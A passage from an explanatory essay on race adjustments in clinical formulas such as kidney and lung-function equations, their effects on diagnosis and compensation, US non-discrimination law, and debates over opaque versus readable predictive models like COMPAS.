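Medical students led the early campaign against these adjustments, which gained support after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. A task force of two American kidney organisations recommended an equation for kidney function without race in 2021, and the American Thoracic Society recommended one for lung function in 2023. That year the American Heart Association also introduced PREVENT, a set of heart-risk equations without race, which American cholesterol guidelines adopted in 2026.

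Supporters of removal argue that race is a social category and not a reliable guide to how a particular patient's organs work. This argument is limited on its own, because a social category can still help predict illness. The way a society treats people affects what they breathe, what they eat and whether they see a doctor. Supporters also object that an adjustment can treat the effects of poverty or pollution as normal for Black people. This objection is stronger, at least for lung function, where the adjustment defines what counts as healthy.

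Removing race from the kidney equation made it less accurate in one respect. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024) reports that in validation studies the new equation underestimated kidney function in Black patients and overestimated it in everyone else. Supporters expected the lower estimates to bring Black patients earlier diagnosis and treatment. In effect, they thought it worse to miss kidney disease in a Black patient than to suspect it wrongly, which is the kind of judgement a loss function expresses.

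Two societies refused to remove race from their calculators, one for thoracic surgery risks and the other for osteoporotic fractures. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that the societies thought the loss of accuracy would disproportionately affect underserved groups and be unfair to them. Suppose an operation has a 6% risk of death for a minority who make up a tenth of patients, and a 3% risk for everyone else with the same test results. A calculator that leaves out group membership would estimate a 3.3% risk for everyone. That is nearly right for the majority, but minority patients would agree to surgery after hearing a figure little more than half their real risk.

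The public seems less troubled by race in clinical formulas than medical societies are. Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries and found that 75.3% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as a predictor and 47.1% with postcode. PREVENT's optional measure of deprivation is based on postcode, the less accepted predictor. Respondents also preferred the race-specific lung equations to the race-averaged one, by 40.0% to 28.2%. But in a separate survey of 66 American lung specialists, 64% preferred the race-averaged equation and 9% recommended the race-specific ones.

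### What counts as a normal breath

In the most common lung test, a patient breathes out as hard as possible into a machine called a spirometer, which records the volume of air that leaves the lungs in the first second. A tall person of 25 usually breathes out more than a short person of 80, so doctors compare the result with a reference value, the volume expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height.

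Clinicians can express a patient's lung function as a percentage of the reference value or as a z-score, which measures how far the result is from the expected value relative to the spread among healthy people. By convention, a result is abnormal if it falls within the range of the lowest 5% of healthy people, so about one healthy person in twenty gets an abnormal result. Depending on the country and the guideline, the comparison can affect a diagnosis, the choice of drugs, priority for a lung transplant, eligibility for a job as a firefighter or the size of a disability payment.

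The equations that supply the reference values are predictive models. For someone with damaged lungs, they predict how much air that person would breathe out if the lungs were healthy. Nobody can observe this amount, so nobody can check the prediction against the patient's own records.

In 2012 an international group, the Global Lung Function Initiative, published equations with separate reference values for white, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people, and an average for everyone else. A Black patient's result counted as normal if it fell within the normal range for healthy Black people. In 2022 researchers used the same data to produce a single equation, GLI-Global, which leaves race out and gives each of the four groups equal weight. The American Thoracic Society now recommends it for everyone. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function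 Initiative Coefficients* (2025) gives some of the reasons, including evidence that the race-specific equations may lead doctors to underestimate lung disease and overlook emphysema in Black patients.

### The assumption inside the race-averaged equation

Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that any race-averaged equation rests on an assumption about why Black and white Americans differ in lung function, although people often describe one such equation, GLI-Global, as making none. They treat each person's lung function as an ideal volume minus a deficit caused by harmful exposures such as polluted air or dangerous work. The average gap between two groups could then come from different ideal volumes, different deficits or both.

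Let $W$ be the 2012 reference value for a white person, $B$ the 2012 value for a Black person of the same age, sex and height, and $G$ the GLI-Global value for both. The share of the gap that GLI-Global treats as a deficit is

$$\phi=\frac{G-B}{W-B}$$

If $G$ equals $B$, the share is zero, and the equation treats the whole gap as normal. If $G$ equals $W$, the share is 100%, and the equation treats the whole gap as the result of harm.

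Adibi and Sadatsafavi estimated the share using lung tests taken between 2007 and 2012 by 9,878 adults in NHANES, a large American health survey. They moved the 2012 reference value for each of the 2,089 Black adults towards the white one by different fractions of the gap, and calculated z-scores each time. The z-scores came closest to those from GLI-Global when the fraction was 62%. For Asian adults, it was 39%.

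In an invented example, a Black man breathes out 2.8 litres in the first second. The 2012 reference value for a man of his age and height is 3.5 litres if he is Black and 4.0 litres if he is white.

| Share of the gap treated as harm | Reference value | His result as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (race-specific equation) | 3.50 litres | 80% |
| 26% (see below) | 3.63 litres | 77% |
| 62% (GLI-Global) | 3.81 litres | 73% |
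| 100% (white reference value for everyone) | 4.00 litres | 70% |

An earlier study that Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite and helped write compared each group with white Americans. It estimated that social factors explain 26.3% of the gap for Black adults and 6.6% for Asian adults. The shares built into GLI-Global are far higher for both groups. That doesn't prove they are too high, because a survey of adults may miss earlier harms such as a childhood spent beside a busy road. The real share for Black adults could be well above 26%. Adibi and Sadatsafavi present the 62% as a description of the equation, not as an estimate of how much harm people have suffered.

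The 62% figure results from the developers' decision to give four groups equal weight; nobody chose it directly. Critics have questioned both the weights and the groups, some of which rely on labels that investigators gave to everyone at a study site. The developers answer that the weights make very little difference.

More research could narrow the range of plausible shares, but doctors would still have to decide what a reference value is for. If the aim is to detect damage, it makes sense to compare patients with people whose lungs have not been harmed. Even a correct share would not do this, because it would only compare Black patients with the white average, and pollution and dangerous work harm white people's lungs too.

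### Testing the equations against later illness

Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by asking which equation better predicts symptoms, hospital stays or death. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show why this is a poor test. They studied survey participants who had smoked or had a lung complaint, and added a third equation that was obviously wrong because it gave everyone the same expected volume, regardless of age, sex or height.

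They then measured how often each equation gave a worse score to someone who died within ten years than to someone who survived. The race-specific equations did so 60% of the time, GLI-Global 64% and the wrong equation 79%. The wrong equation probably did so most often because it doesn't correct for age. Old people breathe out less air and die sooner, so its scores partly measure age. That makes it good at predicting death but useless for judging whether an old person's lungs are healthy for their age.

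Mortality data give better support for a common reference value. In 2012, Burney and Hooper found that Black and white people with the same lung volume had the same risk of death. If so, a Black patient and a white patient who both score 80% on race-specific equations have different outlooks, because the Black patient is breathing out less air. A common reference value puts both patients on one scale, much as calibration does for risk scores.

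Race-specific equations satisfy a different idea of fairness, because they label about the same share of healthy people abnormal in every group. GLI-Global, the common scale, labels a larger share of Black people than of white people abnormal. As with the probation risk scores, no equation can satisfy both ideas while average lung volumes differ between groups. A doctor looking for disease has good reason to prefer the common scale, but an employer who uses it to screen applicants will turn away more Black people.

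### Protecting a job and denying compensation

In 1978 the American workplace safety regulator issued a cotton dust standard that required a race adjustment in lung tests. The adjustment was meant to stop employers from rejecting Black applicants whose results were low by white standards. It later made it harder for sick Black workers to show that their lungs were damaged.

Suppose the man in the example applies for a job that requires a score of at least 75%. He qualifies under the race-specific equation, which gives him 80%, but not under GLI-Global, which gives him 73%. Now suppose he has worked for years with asbestos and applies for compensation, which goes to people who score below 75%. With the same lungs and the same cut-off, he qualifies under GLI-Global but not under the race-specific equation.

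The change also affects white workers. A white man of the same age and height who breathes out 2.9 litres scores 72.5% under the race-specific equation and 76% under GLI-Global, so he would lose his compensation. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (2023) reports that under GLI-Global, the recorded severity of lung disease rose for 22.8% of Black patients and fell for 19.3% of white patients.

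In the 1990s, the asbestos manufacturer Owens Corning argued in a Baltimore court that Black workers could not join a lawsuit over lung damage because they did not meet race-specific criteria for impairment. The company relied on guidelines from the American Thoracic Society and the American Medical Association. In 1999, Judge Joseph Kaplan reversed his earlier guidance and refused to apply the race-based limits.

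*Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2025) reports that most American states still base workers' compensation on the American Medical Association's guides to impairment, which have adjusted for race since 1984. It cites estimates that a general switch to race-neutral equations could change the impairment ratings of millions of workers and redistribute millions of dollars a year in disability payments to veterans.

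They doubt that the test measures disability at all, so they don't think a new equation is enough. Officials adopted the test in the mid-twentieth century as a quick substitute for exercise tests, but early studies found differences of up to 150% between the exercise capacity it predicted and people's actual capacity. Even the 1974 asbestos study found that Black and white men needed the same amount of air for the same exercise. Comparing someone with a healthy person of the same race may therefore be irrelevant to deciding whether they can do a job.

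Khazanchi and colleagues want assessors to give more weight to symptoms, the need for extra oxygen and what a person can still do. They also suggest treating lung function as a continuous scale, so that a small difference in a test result would no longer move someone into another payment class. In July 2024, three of the group persuaded the guides' editorial panel to recommend GLI-Global in the next update. When Khazanchi and colleagues wrote, some federal programmes, including some for veterans, still required race-based equations.

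They also propose revisiting past decisions, with doctors and agencies encouraging people disadvantaged by the old equations to apply for a new rating. They suggest a transition period in which assessors could still accept the old equations for workers whose payments would fall. They insist that the old ratings were no more correct than the new ones, but that may not reassure a worker who has planned around a payment.

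### How often race changes a decision

Most disputed formulas predict a disease, so researchers can ask how many decisions depend on race. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) examines this question for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. It starts with recommended formulas that include race and help doctors decide whether to offer statins, drugs to prevent breast cancer or scans for lung cancer.

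To get predictions without race, they calculated each person's risk four times, as if the person were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian, and took a weighted average. Each group's weight was its share of the people with the same other risk factors. Suppose 80% of the people with certain test results are white and have a 6% risk of heart disease, while 20% are Black and have a 10% risk. Everyone with those results gets a prediction of 6.8%. The method imitates a model trained without race, including any use such a model makes of other features as proxies for race.

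Removing race from the formulas changed many predictions considerably. The formulas then understated Black patients' risks of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer, and overstated Asian patients' risks of breast and lung cancer. But 98% of people received the same decision on cardiovascular disease, 97% on breast cancer and 95% on lung cancer. For example, a patient whose predicted risk falls from 20% to 16% gets statins either way, because both figures are above the 7.5% threshold.

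The decisions that did change mattered less than one might expect. Coots and colleagues gave a value of 1 to treating someone who would otherwise develop the disease. They assumed that the benefits and downsides of treatment are equal at the threshold, so the downside of statins is 0.075 for everyone who takes them. A patient with a real risk of 8% who misses out on statins therefore loses 0.08 − 0.075, or 0.005. For cardiovascular disease, using the formula without race instead of treating nobody increased the total benefit by 388 units per 10,000 people, and adding race increased it by about 2 more. The gain from adding race was no more than 17 units per 10,000 people for any racial group and disease.

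These small averages can add up across a large population. Two units per 10,000 adults would come to 20,000 units among 100 million, and each unit is worth as much as treating one person who needs it. Someone who thinks that race in formulas encourages doctors to see racial differences as biological could still think removing it is worth the loss, but both sides can use the calculation to see roughly how large that loss is.

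The result changes if there are only enough statins for patients with a predicted risk above 12%, about a quarter of those in the study. A patient with a real risk of 13% who misses out loses 0.13 − 0.075, or 0.055, eleven times as much as the patient with a risk of 8%. Coots and colleagues estimate that using race here would add about 80 units per 10,000 people for Black patients to the 533 they get from the formula without race. A hospital that has to ration places therefore has more reason to worry about leaving race out than a doctor who can offer a drug to anyone likely to benefit.

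All of this assumes that the formulas with race are right. If doctors under-diagnose a disease in one group, a formula that includes race may repeat the mistake. Coots and colleagues also used a single threshold for each decision. With several thresholds separating low, medium and high risk, more patients would change category.

### Heart and kidney patients near a threshold

The choice of patients can make a change look harmless, as in an Amsterdam study that Mensah reviews. Huisman and colleagues (2026) applied the old and new kidney equations to 21,617 adults. The new equation lowered the estimates for Ghanaian and African Surinamese participants by 9 to 10 points. Yet the two equations agreed almost perfectly on who had chronic kidney disease, and which one was used made little difference to predictions of heart risk.

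Most participants had estimates well above 60, the level below which an estimate counts as a sign of kidney disease. Their average age was 44, and only 1.2% had an estimate below 60. Protein in the urine, which the equation doesn't affect, is another sign of the disease and accounted for most cases. Among Ghanaian participants, the share with an estimate below 60 doubled from 1.4% to 2.9%. Mensah points out that a fall of 9 or 10 points hardly matters to someone at 85 but can be decisive near 60. The study didn't follow participants over time, so it can't show which equation better predicts heart attacks or kidney failure.

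One reason to keep race in a formula comes from a Pennsylvania study, *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (Harris, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which followed 6,940 patients of one health system. Within three years, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients had heart disease, a stroke or heart failure. Harris and colleagues calculate that leaving race out of their model would understate the risk of a typical Black patient by about 3 percentage points.

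That figure probably overstates the effect of training a model without race, because it comes from deleting the race term and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged. Retraining would raise everyone's baseline, since 59% of the patients were Black, and by the published formula the shortfall for a typical Black patient would then be nearer 1 point. The race term was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero (the odds ratio was 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.27). Most of the difference between Black and white patients seems to come from other features in the model, such as age and blood pressure. These patients also had far higher risks than the general population, so the result is weak evidence on whether PREVENT should include race.

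Even when a new formula changes a patient's diagnosis, it may not change their care. Stanford's hospitals and clinics adopted the new kidney equation in December 2021, and researchers there examined the records of 574,194 adults from 2019 to 2023, 5% of them Black. The new equation put Black patients in more severe stages of kidney disease, as intended, but Stanford HAI reports no meaningful change in referrals or visits to kidney specialists. The study covered only one health system, and referrals may depend more on how busy doctors are and on patients' insurance than on a small change in estimated kidney function.

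Transplants may be different, because the national organ network changed the formula and also required transplant centres to credit Black patients with the waiting time they would have had under the new equation. A patient who gains two years of waiting time moves up the list without needing a doctor to interpret the new estimate. Nolen writes that recent studies suggest the reforms have improved access to transplants and may have saved lives.

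Old adjustments can also survive in medical records. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026), in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, warn that removing race from a model fails when its other inputs are already race-corrected. Suppose a hospital trains a new model on kidney function estimates from 2015. Even if the model leaves out race, every Black patient's estimate is still higher because of the old adjustment. The hospital would have to recalculate the estimates from the original blood tests. For some decisions, it could also measure cystatin C, a protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does, so estimates based on it have less need for the old assumption about Black patients' muscles.

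### What American law requires of clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health-care law, forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", as McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* explains. The term includes tools for diagnosis, predicting risk and allocating resources, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Patients gain protections against discrimination*.

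Since May 2025, hospitals and clinicians covered by the rule have had to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination by such tools. The rule does not ban race as a feature, but the government's guidance mentions the harms of race-based lung equations, and Khazanchi and colleagues think anyone still using these equations may be breaking the rule. When they wrote, it was unclear how the Trump administration would enforce the rule.

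The provision on decision tools has survived so far. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts, which don't include the provision on decision tools, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

A second change may weaken the rule on decision tools. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In July 2026 the health department announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations (HHS, 2026). LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions From Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change took effect at once and that the department did not invite public comment. The change does not repeal the rule, but it may affect which tools the department is willing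 to call discriminatory.

A lung function equation with a separate formula for Black patients explicitly treats people differently by race, so a patient could challenge it without relying on disparate impact. The algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness did not use race, so a complaint about it would have to rest mainly on its effects.

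## How do these choices differ from the opacity of complex models?

Doctors argued about the kidney and heart equations even though the equations were public. Many complaints about predictive models are instead about opacity, which means that outsiders can't tell how a model turns facts about a person into a score. People often raise opacity together with objections to what a model predicts, as if a clearer model would answer both.

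### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or public body may keep a model secret. Outsiders may have the code but lack the training to read it. Or the model may be so large and complex that even experts with the full code can't follow it.

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) point out that secrecy and lack of expertise are not unique to machine learning. A firm may hide how it makes decisions to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the process, whether or not it uses a computer. A court can order disclosure, and a defendant can hire someone who reads code, but neither remedy helps much when a model has millions of interacting parts.

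COMPAS, the risk score for defendants, uses a secret formula. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, infers from the maker's documentation that the formula is simple enough for people to follow if the company published it. The score depends on more than 130 facts, which staff type in. If they mistype 1% of them, nearly three quarters of defendants will have at least one error in their file. A defendant who can't see the formula can't tell whether the error changed the score. This problem would be just as serious if everyone agreed about what COMPAS should predict.

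People understand a model, in a modest sense, if they can work out in their heads what it predicts for a given person. This is easy with the college's formula, 0.4 × school average − 0.3. An extra mark always adds the same amount to the predicted grade, a higher mark never lowers it, and a tiny change in marks never makes it jump. The formula also has only one feature. Selbst and Barocas discuss all four properties as aids to understanding. A model with three hundred features may have none of them. For example, an extra year of age might raise the predicted risk for some people and lower it for others.

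### Clear rules that make no sense

People can also follow a model perfectly and still be baffled by it. Selbst and Barocas discuss a study which found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer could turn this into a one-sentence hiring rule, but nobody knows why it works. Selbst and Barocas call a model like this nonintuitive, and a model too complex to follow inscrutable. People need a usable description of an inscrutable model's rules, and an account of why a nonintuitive model's rules hold.

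Such accounts are easy to invent. An executive at the company that did the browser study suggested that people who install their own browser are informed consumers who make active choices. This may be true, but people find such stories convincing whether or not they are true. In another case, researchers found that a model for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background of the photographs. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow until they looked it up, and they concluded that the story would have been equally compelling with the animals reversed.

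Intuition therefore catches only some mistakes. Doctors could see that something was wrong when the pneumonia model mentioned earlier linked asthma to a lower risk of death, because they know what asthma does to the lungs. If the model had linked skin cancer to a lower risk, they would not have known whether it was an error or a discovery.

Someone may also understand a rule, accept the evidence for it and still think it unjust. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, separates this complaint from the others in Princeton CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?* (2017). People who make it often say they haven't been given an explanation, when they want a justification. The two are easy to confuse because judges who explain a sentence usually justify it. A judge's painful knee may have contributed to a harsh sentence, but no judge would offer it as a reason.

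### Readable or not, agreed or not

The training formula in the first section treats the target variable and the family of rules as separate choices. Modellers can change either what a model predicts or how easy it is to read without changing the other.

| | Most people agree on the aim | People dispute the aim |
|---|---|---|
| People can follow the model | A short model of which parts of a power grid will fail | Three rules that predict arrest |
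| People can't follow the model | A neural network that looks for disease in X-rays | A social media feed that maximises clicks on advertisements |

Rudin worked on models of New York's power grid, and the most accurate ones used a few meaningful features. Almost everyone wants fewer power cuts, so people will mostly argue about whether such a model works, though residents might dispute which district the engineers should inspect first.

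The aim of the X-ray model is even less controversial, but its opacity still caused a problem. Rudin cites a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from a particular type of machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can help predict disease even though it doesn't describe the patient's lungs. Doctors and patients would all want to know this, and nobody would need to change their mind about what the model is for.

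The three rules come from a machine-learning procedure called CORELS, which produced them from records in Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

They predict no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, these rules have about the same error rates as COMPAS.

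Replacing COMPAS with these rules would end the secrecy and most of the typing errors, but it would not settle the argument about what courts should predict. The rules still predict arrests, with the same problems, and people in heavily policed neighbourhoods may acquire prior offences faster and so fall under the third rule sooner. The rules also flag a 19-year-old man with no record but not a woman of the same age with no record. Anyone who objected to judging defendants by age or sex would still object, though they could now see exactly which line does it.

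Reading the rules is not even enough to find out how the procedure weighed errors. For that, one needs its objective function:

$$\min_{f}\ \big(\text{share of people misclassified by } f\big)+\lambda\times\big(\text{number of rules in } f\big)$$

The first term gives a false alarm and a missed arrest equal weight. Philadelphia's officials thought a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm, so they would have wanted a different objective. That objective might have produced different rules that were just as short and clear.

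The second term keeps the model readable by penalizing each added rule. If λ is 0.01, the procedure adds a rule only if the rule reduces the share of errors by at least one percentage point. Like the penalty for an extra feature discussed earlier, this penalty can leave a small group with worse predictions.

The hospital example shows the same point about targets more clearly. If each patient's costs stay the same from year to year, the hospital could replace its complicated model with the rule that next year's cost will equal this year's. The rule would be easy to apply, and its predictions would be perfect. But because doctors spend less per illness on patients in group B, those patients would still have to be sicker than patients in group A to get help.

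Few people could follow the calculations that determine the next post in a social media feed, but the feed's aim, to maximise clicks, is easy to state. A parent who thinks this aim harms teenagers can say so without knowing anything about neural networks.

### Explaining the model, the decision or the aim

In *The Means of Prediction*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2025) builds a theory of explanation on this difference, distinguishing three things one might explain about an automated decision. The examples here involve a lender.

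| What someone explains | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The decision function, which turns inputs into decisions | "The score depends mostly on income and missed payments" | To check a model whose objective may have left something out |
| A single decision | "With $1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" | To help one applicant get a different result |
| The decision problem | "We maximise profit, we choose whom to refuse and what interest to charge, and we use bank records" | To let the public argue about the aim |

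According to a favourable review of the book in Spring Magazine, Kasy holds that explanations of the decision function are useful only to engineers, that explanations of single decisions are useful to the people those decisions hurt, and that society as a whole most needs an explanation of the decision problem.

This ranking follows from Kasy's argument that when AI harms people, the algorithm has usually succeeded in maximising an objective that is good for whoever controls the system and bad for others. A health insurer's algorithm that screens out people likely to develop chronic illnesses is doing what the insurer wants. A simpler algorithm with the same objective would screen them out too. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), Kasy proposes requiring anyone who runs an automated decision system to disclose its objective, as a first step towards democratic control.

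Credit scoring gives this view some support. Selbst and Barocas note that a lender might want to minimise defaults, maximise profit or reach people whom other lenders overlook. One lender could use a model's predictions to refuse loans to people with a high risk of default, while another uses the same predictions to find people in poorly served neighbourhoods who will accept a higher interest rate than their risk justifies because nobody else will lend to them. Anyone can judge the second practice predatory without looking at the model. Selbst and Barocas conclude that many questions about justifying a model are "just questions about policy in disguise".

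### Why one explanation cannot justify a rule

Much research on explanation concerns single decisions. A common method looks for the smallest change in a person's features that would have changed the result, such as $1,000 less debt. This is useful to someone who can pay off the debt. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) argues that such an explanation can't show whether the lender was right to judge people by their debts, because it takes that choice for granted. A lender that minimises defaults and a lender that maximises profit could give the applicant the same explanation.

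Some of the most important facts about a rule also appear only in its results across many people. In the probation example, false alarms were more than three times as common in group B as in group A. Everyone flagged could receive an accurate explanation of their own result without learning about the gap.

A single explanation can also make a rule look worse than it is. The college that corrected for biased reference letters could truthfully tell the rejected applicant from group A, "You would have got in if you had belonged to group B." The college used group membership to undo the teachers' under-rating, but the explanation on its own sounds like plain discrimination. Loi and colleagues make the same point about a lender that uses race to equalise its error rates.

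Design publicity is a proposal that organisations publish the design of their models. People would need to know a model's goal, how modellers translated that goal into something measurable, how well the model performs by that measure, and whether the organisation applies the model consistently. They could understand all of this without following the model's internal calculations.

One example of the proposal is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The owners would state their goal of preventing attacks, along with other aims such as treating spectators fairly and not disrupting the match. They would then explain how these goals were translated into an objective for the system. Here, the vendor has trained the system to make as few mistakes as possible, so letting in a terrorist counts the same as turning away an innocent fan. Security experts would immediately object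 to weighting the two errors equally.

If one of 50,000 spectators is a terrorist, a system that never stops anyone is correct 99.998% of the time. A reader can work this out from the published design without seeing any code, but would probably never discover it from an explanation of why the system stopped one particular fan.

Even an ordinary business goal can be translated into a prediction target in more than one way. An airline that wants to predict which customers it will lose has to decide whether someone who flew only on free promotional tickets last year already counts as lost. They do if the airline counts everyone who brought in no revenue, but not if it counts only those who also didn't fly.

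Consistency matters because a good rule doesn't protect people if officials can ignore it. Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that allots scarce life-saving treatment by lottery. An official ignores the lottery to treat the head physician's son, so the decision is unfair even though the lottery was fair. They note that an organisation can prove mathematically, without revealing its rule, that it applied the same one to everyone. Constant retraining makes consistency harder because the same person may get different results in March and April, so Loi and colleagues want organisations to announce and justify such changes.

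Loi and colleagues' boldest claim is that if a model's goals and trade-offs are justifiable and the organisation applies it consistently, all its decisions are just, including the mistaken ones. They borrow this from Rawls, who held that the shares people end up with are just if they result from just institutions. The comparison seems reasonable for a refused loan but is harder to accept when a false alarm puts someone in jail for months. It also applies only once people have accepted the trade-offs, and England's exam consultation showed that people can support published aims and still reject the method. Loi and colleagues want publication to give critics something definite to attack, so that designs can change, but they don't expect it to produce agreement.

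### Testing a model that nobody can read

Kleinberg and colleagues also think outsiders can do without reading the model. They go further and say that no one can find out what an algorithm will do by reading its code, because of mathematical and not just human limits, so one has to run it. This is true of programs in general but not of every program, since anyone can foresee what the three arrest rules will do.

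An investigator with access to the model can change one fact about an applicant, run the model again and see whether the result changes, an experiment nobody can run on a human manager. The investigator can also examine the training data and objective to work out whether a gap in hiring comes from the chosen outcome, the available features or differences between the applicants.

Felten likewise holds that even the most complex model can be used to answer "what if" questions about a particular person. A reader replied below the post that these answers may not generalise. An applicant who knows what would have happened with $500 or $1,000 more income still doesn't know what would have happened with $501 more, because a complex model's output can change unpredictably between those amounts. Investigators therefore need to run many tests, which a regulator can easily do with a copy of the model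 but an applicant can't do with only a rejection letter.

All of this depends on the record-keeping that Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require. Some search and online advertising systems change so fast that there may be no saved version to test later. The researchers warn that without such a requirement, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the hospital algorithm's scores with patients' illnesses, which did not require knowing how the algorithm calculated a score. But no test could establish that the programme ought to serve the sickest patients.

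### The case for readable models

Testing would not satisfy Rudin, who wants models for high-stakes decisions to be ones that people can follow from start to finish. Rudin opposes the common practice of building a complex model and adding a second, simpler one to explain it. If the simple model agrees with the complex one 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and if it always agreed, the complex model would be unnecessary.

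An explanation can also reproduce a model's results without describing how the model produced them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin answers that age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so the formula could reproduce the scores even if COMPAS depended on race only through them. If the company had published COMPAS, people could have checked this quickly and then debated whether age and criminal history were fair to use.

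Secrecy also causes problems for judges. According to Rudin, the COMPAS score does not depend on how serious the current charge is, so judges are supposed to consider that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score already covers the charge will give it no weight.

Rudin rejects the usual defence of complex models as more accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. When her team worked on the New York power grid, the performance of different methods varied by at most 1% on the same data. Understanding the results helped the team more, because it revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Rudin suggests that the law might forbid complex or secret models for some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations to report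 how well a readable model does on the same task.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, also consider explanations added afterwards to be of very little value to policymakers. But they think that a readable model will sometimes be less accurate, in medicine for example, and that it is better to admit this. Both positions can be right about different data. The evidence from the power grid and Broward County comes from tabular data, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but holds that some kinds of readable model can match it there. Where a readable model is less accurate, somebody has to decide how many extra wrong diagnoses to accept in exchange for a model that doctors can check, and that is a value judgement like any other trade-off between errors.

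### When opacity hides a disputed choice

The law professor Pauline Kim, whom Selbst and Barocas quote, writes that when nobody can interpret a model, "it is not even possible to have the conversation" about whether it relies on acceptable attributes. Her point applies more strongly to features than to targets. A hospital can state in one sentence that its model predicts pneumonia, but if the inputs are the pixels of an X-ray, the public can't tell from a complete list of them what the model relies on.

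In 2022 the radiologist Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that image models could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans with high accuracy. Human experts can't do this, and the researchers could not determine what in the images the models were using. The models could still identify race when the images were badly degraded.

A hospital therefore can't keep race out of an X-ray model by deleting a column. If doctors used to overlook a lung disease more often in Black patients, a model trained on their diagnoses could learn to give Black patients a lower risk for the same signs of disease. Inspecting the inputs wouldn't reveal this, because nobody would have chosen race as a feature. The result doesn't prove that any diagnostic model does this, since a model may not use all the information available to it. To find out, the hospital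 would have to compare the model's errors between racial groups, using a sample of patients whose race is recorded and who have a more reliable diagnosis.

Opacity can also help an organisation pursue an aim other than the one it announces, even when the announced target is unobjectionable. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), an economics paper, describes a financial regulator who worries that lenders use models that understate the risk of their loans so they can take on more debt. A hospital's model might similarly overstate patients' risk of a heart attack, which would lead to more tests and more bills for an insurer.

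Suppose a lender's model assigns a 2% default risk to loans that will default 4% of the time. The regulator can discover this from the defaults without reading the model, but only after the loans have gone bad. If the model were readable, the regulator could ask beforehand why it gives so little weight to missed payments.

An organisation's own explanations are least dependable in such cases. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, reports the argument that a company has little reason to tell rejected borrowers the real basis for its decision, since they might then change just enough to get a loan. Existing methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction, so the company may be able to pick one that sounds harmless.

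An organisation can also hide its aim without a complex model. Chicago's police used a list of the 400 people whom a model ranked as most likely to be involved in violent crime within a year. Selbst and Barocas report that the city sought funding for the project by saying it would offer these people more social services, but in the end only put them under surveillance. Reading the model would not have revealed this, because the change was in how the police used the list.

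Kasy is probably right that most conflicts over such systems are about their aims, but seems to understate what it takes to establish those aims. A rule that organisations must disclose their objectives helps only if someone can check that the disclosed objective is the one they use. Checking this requires either a model that people can read or enough access to test it, so explanations of the decision function are useful to regulators and courts as well as engineers. Explanations can also reveal something that the objective left out by accident. The danger of the pneumonia model's prediction about asthma, for example, did not depend on anyone at the hospital lying about the model's aim.

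How much an outsider needs to see depends on which choice they dispute. One honest sentence stating what the model predicts is enough to start an argument about the target. To dispute how the model weighs errors, they need the loss function, or at least separate counts of false alarms and misses. To dispute its features, they need the list of columns if the model works from a table, but if it works from images or hundreds of related facts, they need the model itself and records of who belongs to which group. A defendant who faces a secret score with an undisclosed target has none of this information, and can't tell whether to object that the court is predicting the wrong thing or that someone entered the wrong date of birth.

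## Who should make these choices?

People who know what a model predicts can object to that choice, but somebody needs the authority to change it. Suppose a county wants a model to rank families who apply for help with their rent. The contractor's data scientists, the housing department, the county's elected council, a judge or the tenants could choose what it predicts. Each has some claim to decide, but is also likely to get something wrong.

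### Who has a claim to decide?

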